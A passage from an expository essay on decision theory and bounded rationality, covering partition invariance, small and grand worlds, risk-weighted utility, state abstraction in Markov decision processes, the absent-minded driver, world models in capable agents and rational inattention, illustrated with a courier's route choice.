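The formula gives the same answer for every partition, a property philosophers call partition invariance. Suppose the agent splits a cell X into two smaller cells, Y and Z. The formula also applies within X, so the value of "A and X" is the average of the values of "A and Y" and "A and Z", weighted by how probable Y and Z are given A and X. Multiplying this average by P(X | A) gives the sum of the two terms that Y and Z would contribute separately.

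An agent that uses Jeffrey's formula can therefore merge states without changing the value of any act, provided that it gives the merged states the right averages. The courier shows what this proviso involves. The full table has four states, made up of an open or closed bridge and light or heavy traffic. Suppose the courier's model tracks only the traffic. Light traffic has a probability of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and so does heavy traffic. The average times by bridge are:

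- Light traffic: (0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 90) / 0.5 = 27 minutes.
- Heavy traffic: (0.35 × 30 + 0.15 × 90) / 0.5 = 48 minutes.

The courier's expected time by bridge is 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 48 = 37.5 minutes, the same as in the full table. If the radio reports heavy traffic before the courier leaves, the model correctly ranks the detour first, at 45 minutes against an average of 48 by bridge.

Suppose the courier instead fills in the same table with typical times. The bridge is open on 90 percent of light-traffic days and 70 percent of heavy-traffic days, so the most common times are 20 and 30 minutes. These figures always make the bridge look better, so the courier takes it even on heavy-traffic days and loses 3 minutes on average on those days. The error arises because the closed bridge is missing from the figures as well as from the list of states. The coarseness of the partition is not the cause,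 since both versions of the model track the same two states.

A model with wrong figures can still lead to the right choice. Without a traffic report, the typical times give an estimate of 25 minutes for the bridge, which is 12.5 minutes too low, but the bridge is still the better choice. A courier can also get the right averages without thinking about bridge closures, by recording how long each trip takes. The average for light traffic will settle near 27 minutes, because the log includes the days when the bridge was closed. But these averages go out of date as soon as closures become more or less frequent, and a model that tracks only traffic gives no direct way to correct them.

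Jeffrey's formula moves Savage's difficulty from the probabilities to the values. An agent no longer needs a prize that is worth the same in every state, but it needs to know the average value of each act within each cell of its partition. The formula does not help the agent find those averages if it has no record of similar cases and has not thought of the possibilities that make up the cell.

### Is there a grand world to agree with?

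Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects to modern Bayesians who treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, since Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, describe a small-world problem in which a manufacturer wants to use as little tin as possible for a can that holds 12 ounces of soup. Solid geometry gives the design that uses the least tin. An engineer who designs a flight control system works outside a small world, where operating conditions are so complex and uncertain that there may be no optimal answer.

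Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's small worlds. The agent may be unable to settle on a single probability function, may not know which consequence an act would have in a given state, or may have an incomplete list of states.

Binmore's reading fits Savage's remarks about the proverbs, but fits section 5.5 less well. There, Savage wrote that the idea of a single decision about how to live had guided his whole argument, and he defined a satisfactory small world by comparing its probabilities and utilities with those of the grand world. His remarks about the proverbs may be compatible with that section if he meant only that nobody could carry out the grand-world analysis, not that its standard was wrong. But if the theory does not apply to the grand world, an agent has no grand-world probabilities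 to compare with its small-world ones.

The philosopher James Joyce holds instead that an agent's small-world judgments should agree with those it would make in the best grand-world refinement of its problem. On this view, the typical times are flawed because they lead to the wrong choice in heavy traffic, judged by the courier's own more detailed table. An agent can also test its model without building the grand world, by comparing it with a slightly finer model. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the advice is right, because a still finer model might reverse it.

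Joyce's standard is clearest when the agent has merged states it could easily tell apart. The courier has a view about how often the bridge is closed, so the coarse model has a definite average to match. Binmore's doubts have more force when a person has never considered the possibilities in question, because it is harder to say what their judgments "would be".

### What the theory asks an agent to imagine

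Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object to a different feature of Savage's system. His proof requires that for every consequence there is an act that produces it in every state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The assumption requires an act that yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu describe a traveller who chooses to fly to a nearby city and finds at the airport that the flight has been cancelled. "Arrived by plane on time" is impossible in that state, but the assumption requires that the traveller be able to consider an act that leads to it, or to something equally good, in every state.

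They prove that the theory needs only two constant acts, each of which gives the same consequence in every state, as long as the agent prefers one act to the other. The result covers only acts with a finite number of possible consequences, but they argue that a decision theory needs no more than this. Their agent is more realistic only in what it must imagine, since it still has unlimited powers of logic and computation.

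The result makes Savage's theory easier to believe, but it does not remove the small-world problem. It relies on two consequences with fixed, different values. Savage needed the same assumption to guarantee that small-world and grand-world probabilities agree, and he admitted that the idea of such a consequence takes the grand world seriously.

### When can an agent ignore what it has never thought of?

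Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when an agent unaware of some possibilities will still choose as a fully aware agent would. They divide everything relevant to the agent's life into what it has considered (the small world) and what it has not. Each part includes both events and the agent's own possible decisions. The best choice in the small world is part of the best overall plan if two conditions hold.

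One condition is that the considered events are statistically independent of the unconsidered ones. The other concerns utility, which must take the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂,

where u₁ is the utility from the considered matters, u₂ is the utility from the rest, and k is a constant for which 1 + k × u₁ and 1 + k × u₂ are always positive. When k is zero, the two utilities simply add up, and independence is unnecessary. When k is not zero, the equation is equivalent to

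1 + k × u = (1 + k × u₁) × (1 + k × u₂).

If the two parts are independent, the expected value of u₁ × u₂ is the product of their expected values. The agent can then make the best choice for u₁ without knowing anything about u₂.

Utility takes this form for someone whose consequences are all sums of money and whose attitude to a given gamble does not change with wealth. Economists call this attitude constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose a homeowner has utility 1 − exp(−c/100,000) for c dollars. She faces a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 flood loss, and full insurance costs $25,000. Considering only the flood, she should pay at most about $15,900, so she declines. Her model leaves out a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 in earnings. If that loss is independent of floods, her limit is still about $15,900 and declining is right. If she would lose the earnings because the storm that floods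 her house also closes her workplace, her limit rises to about $33,500 and she should buy the insurance, though her model still recommends declining.

These conditions are sufficient, but an agent cannot check them from the inside, because they concern the very things it has not considered. They are more useful to an adviser or modeller who sees more of the situation. Grant and Quiggin also extend them to an agent whose awareness grows over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, the agent can look back on its earlier decisions with its wider awareness and still find them right, apart from any news it has received since. (Dietrich's theorem on changing awareness concerns what should happen to its credences and utilities when it makes such a discovery.)

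### Why risk-weighted theories need more detail

All these results assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Some philosophers think that a rational agent may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, and merging outcomes is then more dangerous. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the leading theory of this kind. In working out how much an outcome contributes to the value of a gamble, it takes into account the probability of getting something strictly better, as Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best,

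REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂),

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting u₃, and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk, because possible improvements count for less than their probability.

Buchak's theory can explain a pattern of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953:

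| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Maximizing expected utility can't produce both preferences, whatever the utility function. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and preferring C to D means the opposite. Buchak's formula can fit both preferences. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, it gives 1 for A and 0.9901 for B, and 0.02 for C and 0.0121 for D.

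However, the formula is not partition invariant. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 5/9. If the two worse outcomes are merged and assigned their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, and its value falls to 4/9. An agent offered a certain utility of 1/2 would take the gamble under the detailed description and refuse it under the coarse one. Merging outcomes changes how bad the worst case is and how likely it is, and the theory is sensitive to both. Under ordinary expected utility, the merged outcome gets its average, 1/2, and the gamble is worth 1 under either description.

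Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to fully specified outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines her explanation of Allais's gambles, because a million dollars is not a fully specified outcome. The winner might still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. To represent this uncertainty, they replaced each sum in the table with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on the old value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The risk-weighted values became about 0.887 for A and 0.900 for B, so the agent preferred B to A but still preferred C to D. No other power of p that they tried in place of p² restored the usual pattern at this standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.1 allowed the usual pattern, but only if the agent was almost completely certain that bad luck would not cancel out the benefit of the million.

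In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers that the curves should be skewed rather than symmetrical. A million dollars makes the worst possibilities much less likely, so its utilities should cluster near a high value with a long tail of worse outcomes, while the utilities of life without it should have a long tail of better outcomes. With such curves, and a smaller gap between the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, she recovers the usual preferences for a spread of up to 0.17. She concedes that these figures are speculative.

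She also argues that people who consider Allais's gambles treat the sums of money as final outcomes, as one does in a thought experiment. If the sums are final outcomes, their reasoning is sound and her theory captures it. But if receiving a million dollars is really a further gamble, they have misapplied that reasoning, and the theory is not at fault for failing to support their choice.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of ideal choice, but it doesn't help an agent that never gets as far as fully specified outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg argue that if such an agent could decide where to stop describing outcomes and treat any further detail as irrelevant, its choices would depend on how it happened to frame the problem, since the interest on a million dollars is bound to matter to it in some other decision. They suggest that even an agent that accepts Buchak's theory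 would do better to maximize ordinary expected utility in its small models. Buchak argues that, on plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world, and ordinary expected utility gives the same answer there as in a small world with the right averages.

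## Which details can an agent ignore without choosing worse?

In a single choice, an agent can safely merge states if it gives each group the right average. In a sequence of choices, earlier choices affect which states in a group the agent is likely to reach later, so the right average for a group may depend on how the agent behaves.

The standard description of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, acts, a reward for each act in each state, and the probability that an act taken in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and act, regardless of how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an act in every state. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the agent chooses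 as well as possible afterwards, the value of taking act a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summing over all next states s′,

where R is the reward and V(s′) is the value of the best act in s′. The best policy takes the act with the highest Q in each state. It never needs to toss a coin or remember the past, because the state already contains everything relevant.

### Five rules for merging states

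A state abstraction is a rule that groups states so that an agent can plan over the groups. Each group's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those of its members. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the many proposed rules into five kinds in 2006. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize what each one preserves, both for an agent that plans with a known model and for one that learns action values by trial and error (a method called Q-learning):

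| Merged states must share | Planning over the groups | Q-learning over the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The value of every act under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The value of every act under the best policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The best act and its value | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy, though the values may never settle |
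| The best act only | Can find a worse policy | Can find a worse policy |

The rules run from strictest to loosest, and looser rules allow larger groups. Suppose a courier earns 10 on delivery in one village, and in another earns 5 on delivery and 5 at the next stop. Without discounting, delivering is worth the same in both villages, but the immediate rewards differ, so only the strictest rule puts the villages in separate groups.

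An agent that merges states because they share a best act can still act well once it reaches one of them, but it may choose badly when deciding which one to reach. Suppose the courier starts at a depot and can drive north or south. Delivering is the best act in both towns, but it earns 10 in the north and 2 in the south, and the northern road costs 1 more. Driving north is therefore worth 9 and driving south 2. If the courier merges the towns and gives them equal weight, it values delivery in either town at 6. North then appears to be worth 5 and south 6, so the courier drives south.

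Walsh and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves on a grid and can also change a colour and a counter, neither of which helps it. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so colour affects the value of that action, but changing it is never the best action. With ten colours and ten counter readings, there are 100 states for each position on the grid. If states can be merged only when every action has the same value in each, the 100 reduce to ten. If merged states need to share only the best action and its value, the 100 reduce to one. If they need to share only the best action, the agent can also drop one of its two position coordinates, and planning then fails.

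An agent usually has to solve the original problem to find out which states share both a best act and the value of that act, and by then it has no need to simplify. The strictest rule avoids this difficulty because the agent can apply it directly to the model. Walsh and colleagues suggest that the agent solve a sample of related problems, keep the features that mattered in any of them, and ignore the rest in new problems. Their guarantee requires a large sample, and a rare problem may still depend on a feature that didn't matter in the sample.

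### How much does an approximate merger cost?

Exact matches are rare in practice, so agents need to merge states that are only similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, considered groups in which the value of each act differs by at most ε between any two states. With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the plan made over the groups loses at most

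2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, from any starting state.

The proof first shows that merging the states shifts the estimated value of any act by at most ε / (1 − γ). The agent may overrate an inferior act and underrate the best one, each by up to this amount, so a single choice loses at most twice that much value. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

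With γ = 0.95, a policy can earn at most 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 8. If ε is 0.025, the bound is 20, so it doesn't exclude even a policy that earns nothing. In general, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ) / 2. For γ = 0.99, that threshold is only 0.005, even though values can reach 100.

An agent can instead group states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε, which it can check without solving the problem. The guarantee is then far weaker, because the bound also grows with the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.000013.

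Actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues tested the action-value rule on five problems with γ = 0.95. In a ten-state chain, increasing ε reduced the number of groups with no loss, and in a minefield the loss was very small. In a random world of 100 states, no two states had the same action values, so exact merging could not reduce their number, while approximate merging reduced it with a gradual loss of value. In a taxi problem, a little merging caused no loss, but performance then fell sharply. The taxi earns nothing until it delivers its passengers, so it earns nothing if a merger hides how to do this. You cannot tell from ε alone whether a problem has such a sharp drop.

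### The absent-minded driver

These rules avoid merging states that require different acts, but an agent with a poor memory may have to merge them. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein made this problem famous in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man is planning a late drive home along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

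If he plans to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. Suppose that instead he continues with probability p at each exit. His expected payoff is then

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who could tell the exits apart would get 4 and would have no use for chance. Merging the two exits therefore lowers the payoff and also changes the form of the best policy, which is now random.

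A planner that treats the merged exits as an ordinary state does even worse. If each exit has a weight of one half, leaving appears to be worth 2, while continuing now and leaving next time appears to be worth 1.5. The planner therefore recommends leaving, which on the real road always leads to the dangerous area. The averages are wrong because a driver who leaves at every exit never reaches the second one.

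Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the driver also faces a paradox on the road. Suppose he has adopted the best plan. In nine typical trips he reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times, so when he finds himself at an exit, it seems reasonable to give a credence of 9/15, or 3/5, to its being the first. If he now reconsiders p, and assumes that his new choice will apply at both exits, his expected payoff is

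3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This has a maximum of 1.8 at p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. He therefore wants to change a plan that he correctly judged to be best, even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. He should expect to reason the same way at the other exit, but he cannot control that choice from here, so he should treat it as fixed. Suppose he continues at the other exit with probability 2/3. Continuing now then gives an expected payoff of 2 if he is at the first exit, which has probability 3/5, and 1 if he is at the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving now gives 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan of continuing with probability 2/3. For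 these payoffs, no other probability leaves him without a reason to change.

Someone who thinks identical reasoning at the two exits amounts to a single choice may not accept this reply. But the average payoff per trip still gives a reason to doubt the 1.8. A driver who followed the revised plan would earn an average of 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 from the original plan. The calculation on the road averages over visits to exits, so it double-counts trips that reach the second exit, which are the only trips that earn anything.

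### When less detail improves a choice

So far, merging states has never improved a choice, because the agent knew the true probabilities and rewards. An agent that must estimate them from experience has less data for each state the more finely it divides the world. Statisticians describe the resulting trade-off by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

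Bias is the difference between the average estimate, over many possible samples, and the truth. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample.

Suppose deliveries take an average of 30 minutes in one district and 34 in another, and individual trips have a standard deviation of 12 minutes. A new courier has made four trips to each district. A separate average for each district has no bias, so its expected squared error is its variance, 12² / 4 = 36. A single average over all eight trips is centred on 32, so it has a bias of 2 minutes for each district. Its variance is 12² / 8 = 18, and its expected squared error is 2² + 18 = 22. Ignoring the district gives a more accurate estimate until the courier has made 18 trips to each, when the two methods are equally accurate.

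Merging the two districts' averages can also improve the courier's choices. Suppose a job is worth taking if it takes less than 40 minutes on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a courier using separate averages will wrongly refuse work in the slower district about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent using the merged average. But if the cut-off were 32 minutes, the merged average would always be wrong about one district, because it gives the same answer for both.

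Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) treat limited data as a common reason for using state abstraction in planning. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they propose a statistical test for choosing between a finer and a coarser grouping of states. The test weighs the error from merging states that differ against the error from estimating too much from too little data.

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found a similar effect in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999). They used 20 data sets to compare methods for judging which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more homeless people. A rule called take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least reliable and bases the choice on the first one that distinguishes the two. Multiple regression weighs all the cues. On the data used to fit them, regression was right 77 percent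 of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent, although take-the-best used only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

This doesn't show that ignoring the other cues is the best policy. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love built a range of models with simple heuristics at one end and ordinary regression at the other. Models in between, which gave the extra information less weight without discarding it, did best in their simulations. The same is true of the courier. Keeping about 18 percent of the observed difference between the districts brings the expected squared error down from 22 to 21.3. To find that percentage, however, the courier would need to know roughly how different the districts are. (Looking at fewer cues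 can also save time and effort, even when the extra cues would improve the choice.)

### Predicting only what matters for value

Merging states is one way to simplify a model, but there are others. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an agent should judge a model by its results in the calculations the agent will use it for. A planner repeatedly calculates the reward from an act plus the discounted average value of the next state. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states, two models are value equivalent if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in those sets.

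A value-equivalent model gives the correct expected values but can be wrong about everything else. Suppose a road leads to town A half the time and to town C half the time, and a courier values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 2. A model in which the road always leads to B is wrong about the destination on every trip, but it gives the correct average value of 6. If C's value falls to 0, the true average falls to 5, while the model still gives 6.

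Each additional value function that the model must handle rules out some wrong models in this way. In a world with 20 states and 5 acts, a full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues proved a bound that leaves at most 1,000 of them free if the model must give correct results for every act with ten value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. With 20 such functions, only the true table gives correct results.

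The usual way to learn a model is to find the one that makes the observed transitions most probable. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes, this ignores how the agent will use the model, so the model may represent irrelevant aspects of the environment. Grimm and colleagues proved that the usual method can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent could represent one exactly. They then compared it with a value-based method, using the same records of random behaviour for both, on navigating a four-room maze, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. Policies planned with the value-based models generally earned more reward. In the maze and the ball game, the advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity.

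The principle may also help explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without being given the rules. MuZero learns to predict values and other quantities used in planning, and does not try to reproduce everything it observes.

The agent does have to know which policies and value functions it will need. Grimm and colleagues suggest using those the agent can represent, since it could not use any further accuracy. This is reasonable for an agent with a fixed task, but one that must take on new goals will need more value functions, so it can ignore fewer details.

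### What a capable agent must keep

An agent with enough different goals may need a full model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at many goals requiring several steps, anyone who can observe how it responds to these goals can recover its environment's transition probabilities. Their conclusion differs from that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can do without explicit representations because the world is its own best model.

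The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities and at least two acts, where every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

We can recover a probability by giving the agent a choice between incompatible goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a convenient version. To estimate how often a courier finds a bridge open, we ask the courier to try it ten times and to commit in advance to finding it open either at most k times or more than k times. If the bridge is open 80 percent of the time, a good courier will choose "more than k" for every k up to 7, and "at most k" from 8 upwards. The switch between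 7 and 8 gives an estimate of about 0.75. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be 0.795.

For a transition whose true probability is P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the bound is about 0.105 for goals with up to 51 subgoals and 0.053 for goals with up to 201. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception because the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the bound for goals with up to 51 subgoals is 0.021, about twice P, so the agent might never have learned that the event can happen.

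Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 acts. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, with longer records producing more capable agents. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agents' average failure rate was at most 4 percent. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them.

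They conclude that learning to act well across many long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. This does not fully refute Brooks, because the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent stores it in a recognizable form or uses it to plan. The theorem also takes the list of states as given. An agent can ignore any detail within a state that affects neither its goals nor what happens next, so the result is compatible with it being impossible to model the universe completely.

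Nayebi extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and are good only on average. The bound on the average error then has one part that shrinks as the goals get longer and another that stays proportional to the average failure rate, however long the goals are. With one reasonable setting, an average failure rate of 2 percent adds 0.03 to the bound. That is substantial in a world with 20 states, where the average transition probability is 0.05 and guessing zero every time would give an average error of 0.05.

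Nayebi also considers agents that cannot observe the full state and must rely on memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75 percent chance after one and a 25 percent chance after the other. An agent whose memory merges the histories must bet the same way on the event after both, so its average success rate is at least a third lower than it could have been. Like the absent-minded driver, it cannot make up for the missing distinction by choosing better.

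An agent that bets well at even odds reveals only whether an event's probability in its environment is above or below one half. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities in a similar way. If the agent always chooses correctly, using ten evenly spaced chances gives a typical error of at most 0.05.

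An agent with only one goal can know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns from seeing a policy that is best for a single reward function. They assumed that the observer initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, that the agent sees the full state, and that the reward depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. With n states and m acts, the policy provides exactly

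n × log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. There are m^n policies that assign one act to each state. Swapping the labels of acts turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the result.

In a world with 20 states and 5 acts, this comes to about 46 bits, spread over 1,900 unknown probabilities. The observer can rule out all but one in 95 trillion of the possible environments and still know little about most of the individual probabilities. The figure would be lower for an observer who already knew what some of the acts do. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a slightly worse policy would contain.

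The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, however many such goals it has. They prove that such an agent's policy places no useful limit on any individual transition probability. The policy can still contain information. If a courier who wants to reach the depot at the next step always chooses the bridge over the detour, we learn that the bridge is at least as likely to work. But either route's probability of working, taken alone, could be anything from 0 to 1.

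An agent can handle every long goal perfectly without knowing whether one feature of a state causes another. Richens and colleagues note that if the two features always change together, the agent can predict both without this knowledge. It would need the knowledge if someone altered the environment so that one feature no longer followed from the other.

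## How should an agent decide how much detail to represent?

An agent can drop a detail at no cost if it would act the same way without it. Keeping a detail usually takes time, effort or memory, so the agent also has to work out which of the others are worth having. The courier's table contains two distinctions, light or heavy traffic and an open or closed bridge, and the courier could check either before leaving:

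| What the courier finds out | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5 |
| Traffic | 36 |
| Whether the bridge is open | 28.25 |
| Both | 28.25 |

A courier with only a traffic report takes the bridge in light traffic (27 minutes on average) and the detour in heavy traffic (45 minutes), for an overall average of 36 minutes. A courier who knows whether the bridge is open takes the bridge when it is open and the detour when it is closed, for an average of 0.45 × 20 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.15 × 45 = 28.25 minutes. Adding a traffic report would save this courier no time, because in either kind of traffic the bridge is faster than the detour when open and slower when closed.

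Yet traffic is harder to predict than the bridge. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is 1 bit for traffic and 0.72 bits for the bridge. An agent that always tracked whatever it was most uncertain about would choose traffic and save 1.5 minutes instead of 9.25.

### Putting a price on information

The economist Christopher Sims built a theory called rational inattention on this trade-off. The agent may learn as much or as little about the state as it likes, but it pays for what it learns. Its choice comes down to how strongly its act will depend on the state, which we can write as P(a | s), the probability of act a in state s. The agent picks these probabilities to maximize

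Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × u(a, s) − λ × I, summing over all states s and acts a.

The first part is expected utility. In the second, λ is the price of a unit of information, and I is the mutual information between state and act:

I = Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × ln( P(a | s) / P(a) ),

where P(a) is how often the agent does a overall. Mutual information is zero if the agent acts the same way in every state, and grows as its acts reveal more about the state. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Measured in bits, mutual information is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the agent has asked, an interpretation that *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) also gives. The formula ignores anything the agent learns but doesn't act on, because an agent that pays for information has no reason to buy what it won't use.

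A courier who takes the bridge exactly when it is open therefore uses 0.72 bits (0.50 nats) of information, while one who takes it exactly when traffic is light uses a full bit and benefits much less.

To find the best probabilities, hold P(a) fixed and look at one state at a time. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one act to another must gain nothing, so the quantity

u(a, s) − λ × ln( P(a | s) / P(a) )

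must be the same for every act the agent uses. Solving for P(a | s) gives

P(a | s) = P(a) × exp(u(a, s) / λ) / Σ P(b) × exp(u(b, s) / λ), summing over all acts b.

The last step is to find values of P(a) that match the average of P(a | s) over the states. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published this solution in 2015. Without the P(a) terms, the solution would be the softmax rule, or logit formula, which makes better acts more probable but still gives worse ones some chance. The P(a) terms make acts that are usually good more probable.

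Suppose information costs the courier 20 minutes per nat. The best policy is then:

| State | Chance of taking the bridge |
|---|---|
| Open, light traffic | 89% |
| Open, heavy traffic | 86% |
| Closed, light traffic | 20% |
| Closed, heavy traffic | 24% |

This courier focuses mostly on the bridge and almost ignores traffic. The average trip takes 32.1 minutes, and getting the 0.16 nats of information adds 3.2, for a total of 35.3. Finding out for certain whether the bridge is open would add 10 minutes and bring the total to 38.3, which is worse than not looking, but a quick, unreliable glance is still worthwhile.

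As the price rises, the courier looks less and eventually not at all. To find the point where this happens, we can ask whether a courier who always takes the bridge would gain by giving the detour a very small share of the probability. There is no gain if

0.45 × e^(−20/λ) + 0.35 × e^(−15/λ) + 0.05 × e^(50/λ) + 0.15 × e^(45/λ) ≤ 1,

where the numbers in the exponents are how many minutes longer the bridge takes than the detour in each state. This holds once λ reaches about 77 minutes per nat. A courier who could only choose between certainty about the bridge and no information would stop looking much earlier, at about 18.5 minutes per nat.

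Above 77, the courier no longer considers the detour at all. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) treats this as an important feature of the theory because it explains why people seriously consider only some of their options. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that at the other extreme, when information is free, the agent takes the best act in every state.

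### Paying to depart from habit

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun arrived at nearly the same formula from a comparison with thermodynamics. In their theory, information-theoretic bounded rationality, the agent starts with a default probability P₀(a) for each act and pays to move away from it. It maximizes

Σ P(a) × u(a) − λ × Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / P₀(a) ), summing over all acts a.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choice departs from its default. The solution has the same form as before, with P₀(a) in place of P(a). If the agent can also choose a single default for all the states it will face, the best one is its average behaviour, P(a). The average penalty is then λ times the mutual information, and the two theories coincide.

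The penalty here is easiest to understand as the effort of thinking or of overcoming habit. If the bridge is closed, traffic is heavy and λ is again 20, a courier with no habit either way goes to the bridge about 10 percent of the time. A courier who normally takes the bridge on three trips out of four still goes there about 24 percent of the time.

A single penalty on complexity may not be enough to describe a real agent. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) use separate penalties for the complexity of an agent's decisions, of its model of how the world works, and of recognizing what state it is in. They want to estimate these penalties from behaviour to describe, for instance, how flexible a doctor's decisions are.

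### Is mutual information the right cost?

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, not on how alike two states look. Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, and either 49 or 51 of them are red, with equal probability. By this measure, telling the two cases apart with a given accuracy takes exactly as much effort as it would if the numbers were 10 and 90. This seems wrong, because 49 and 51 are harder to tell apart by eye.

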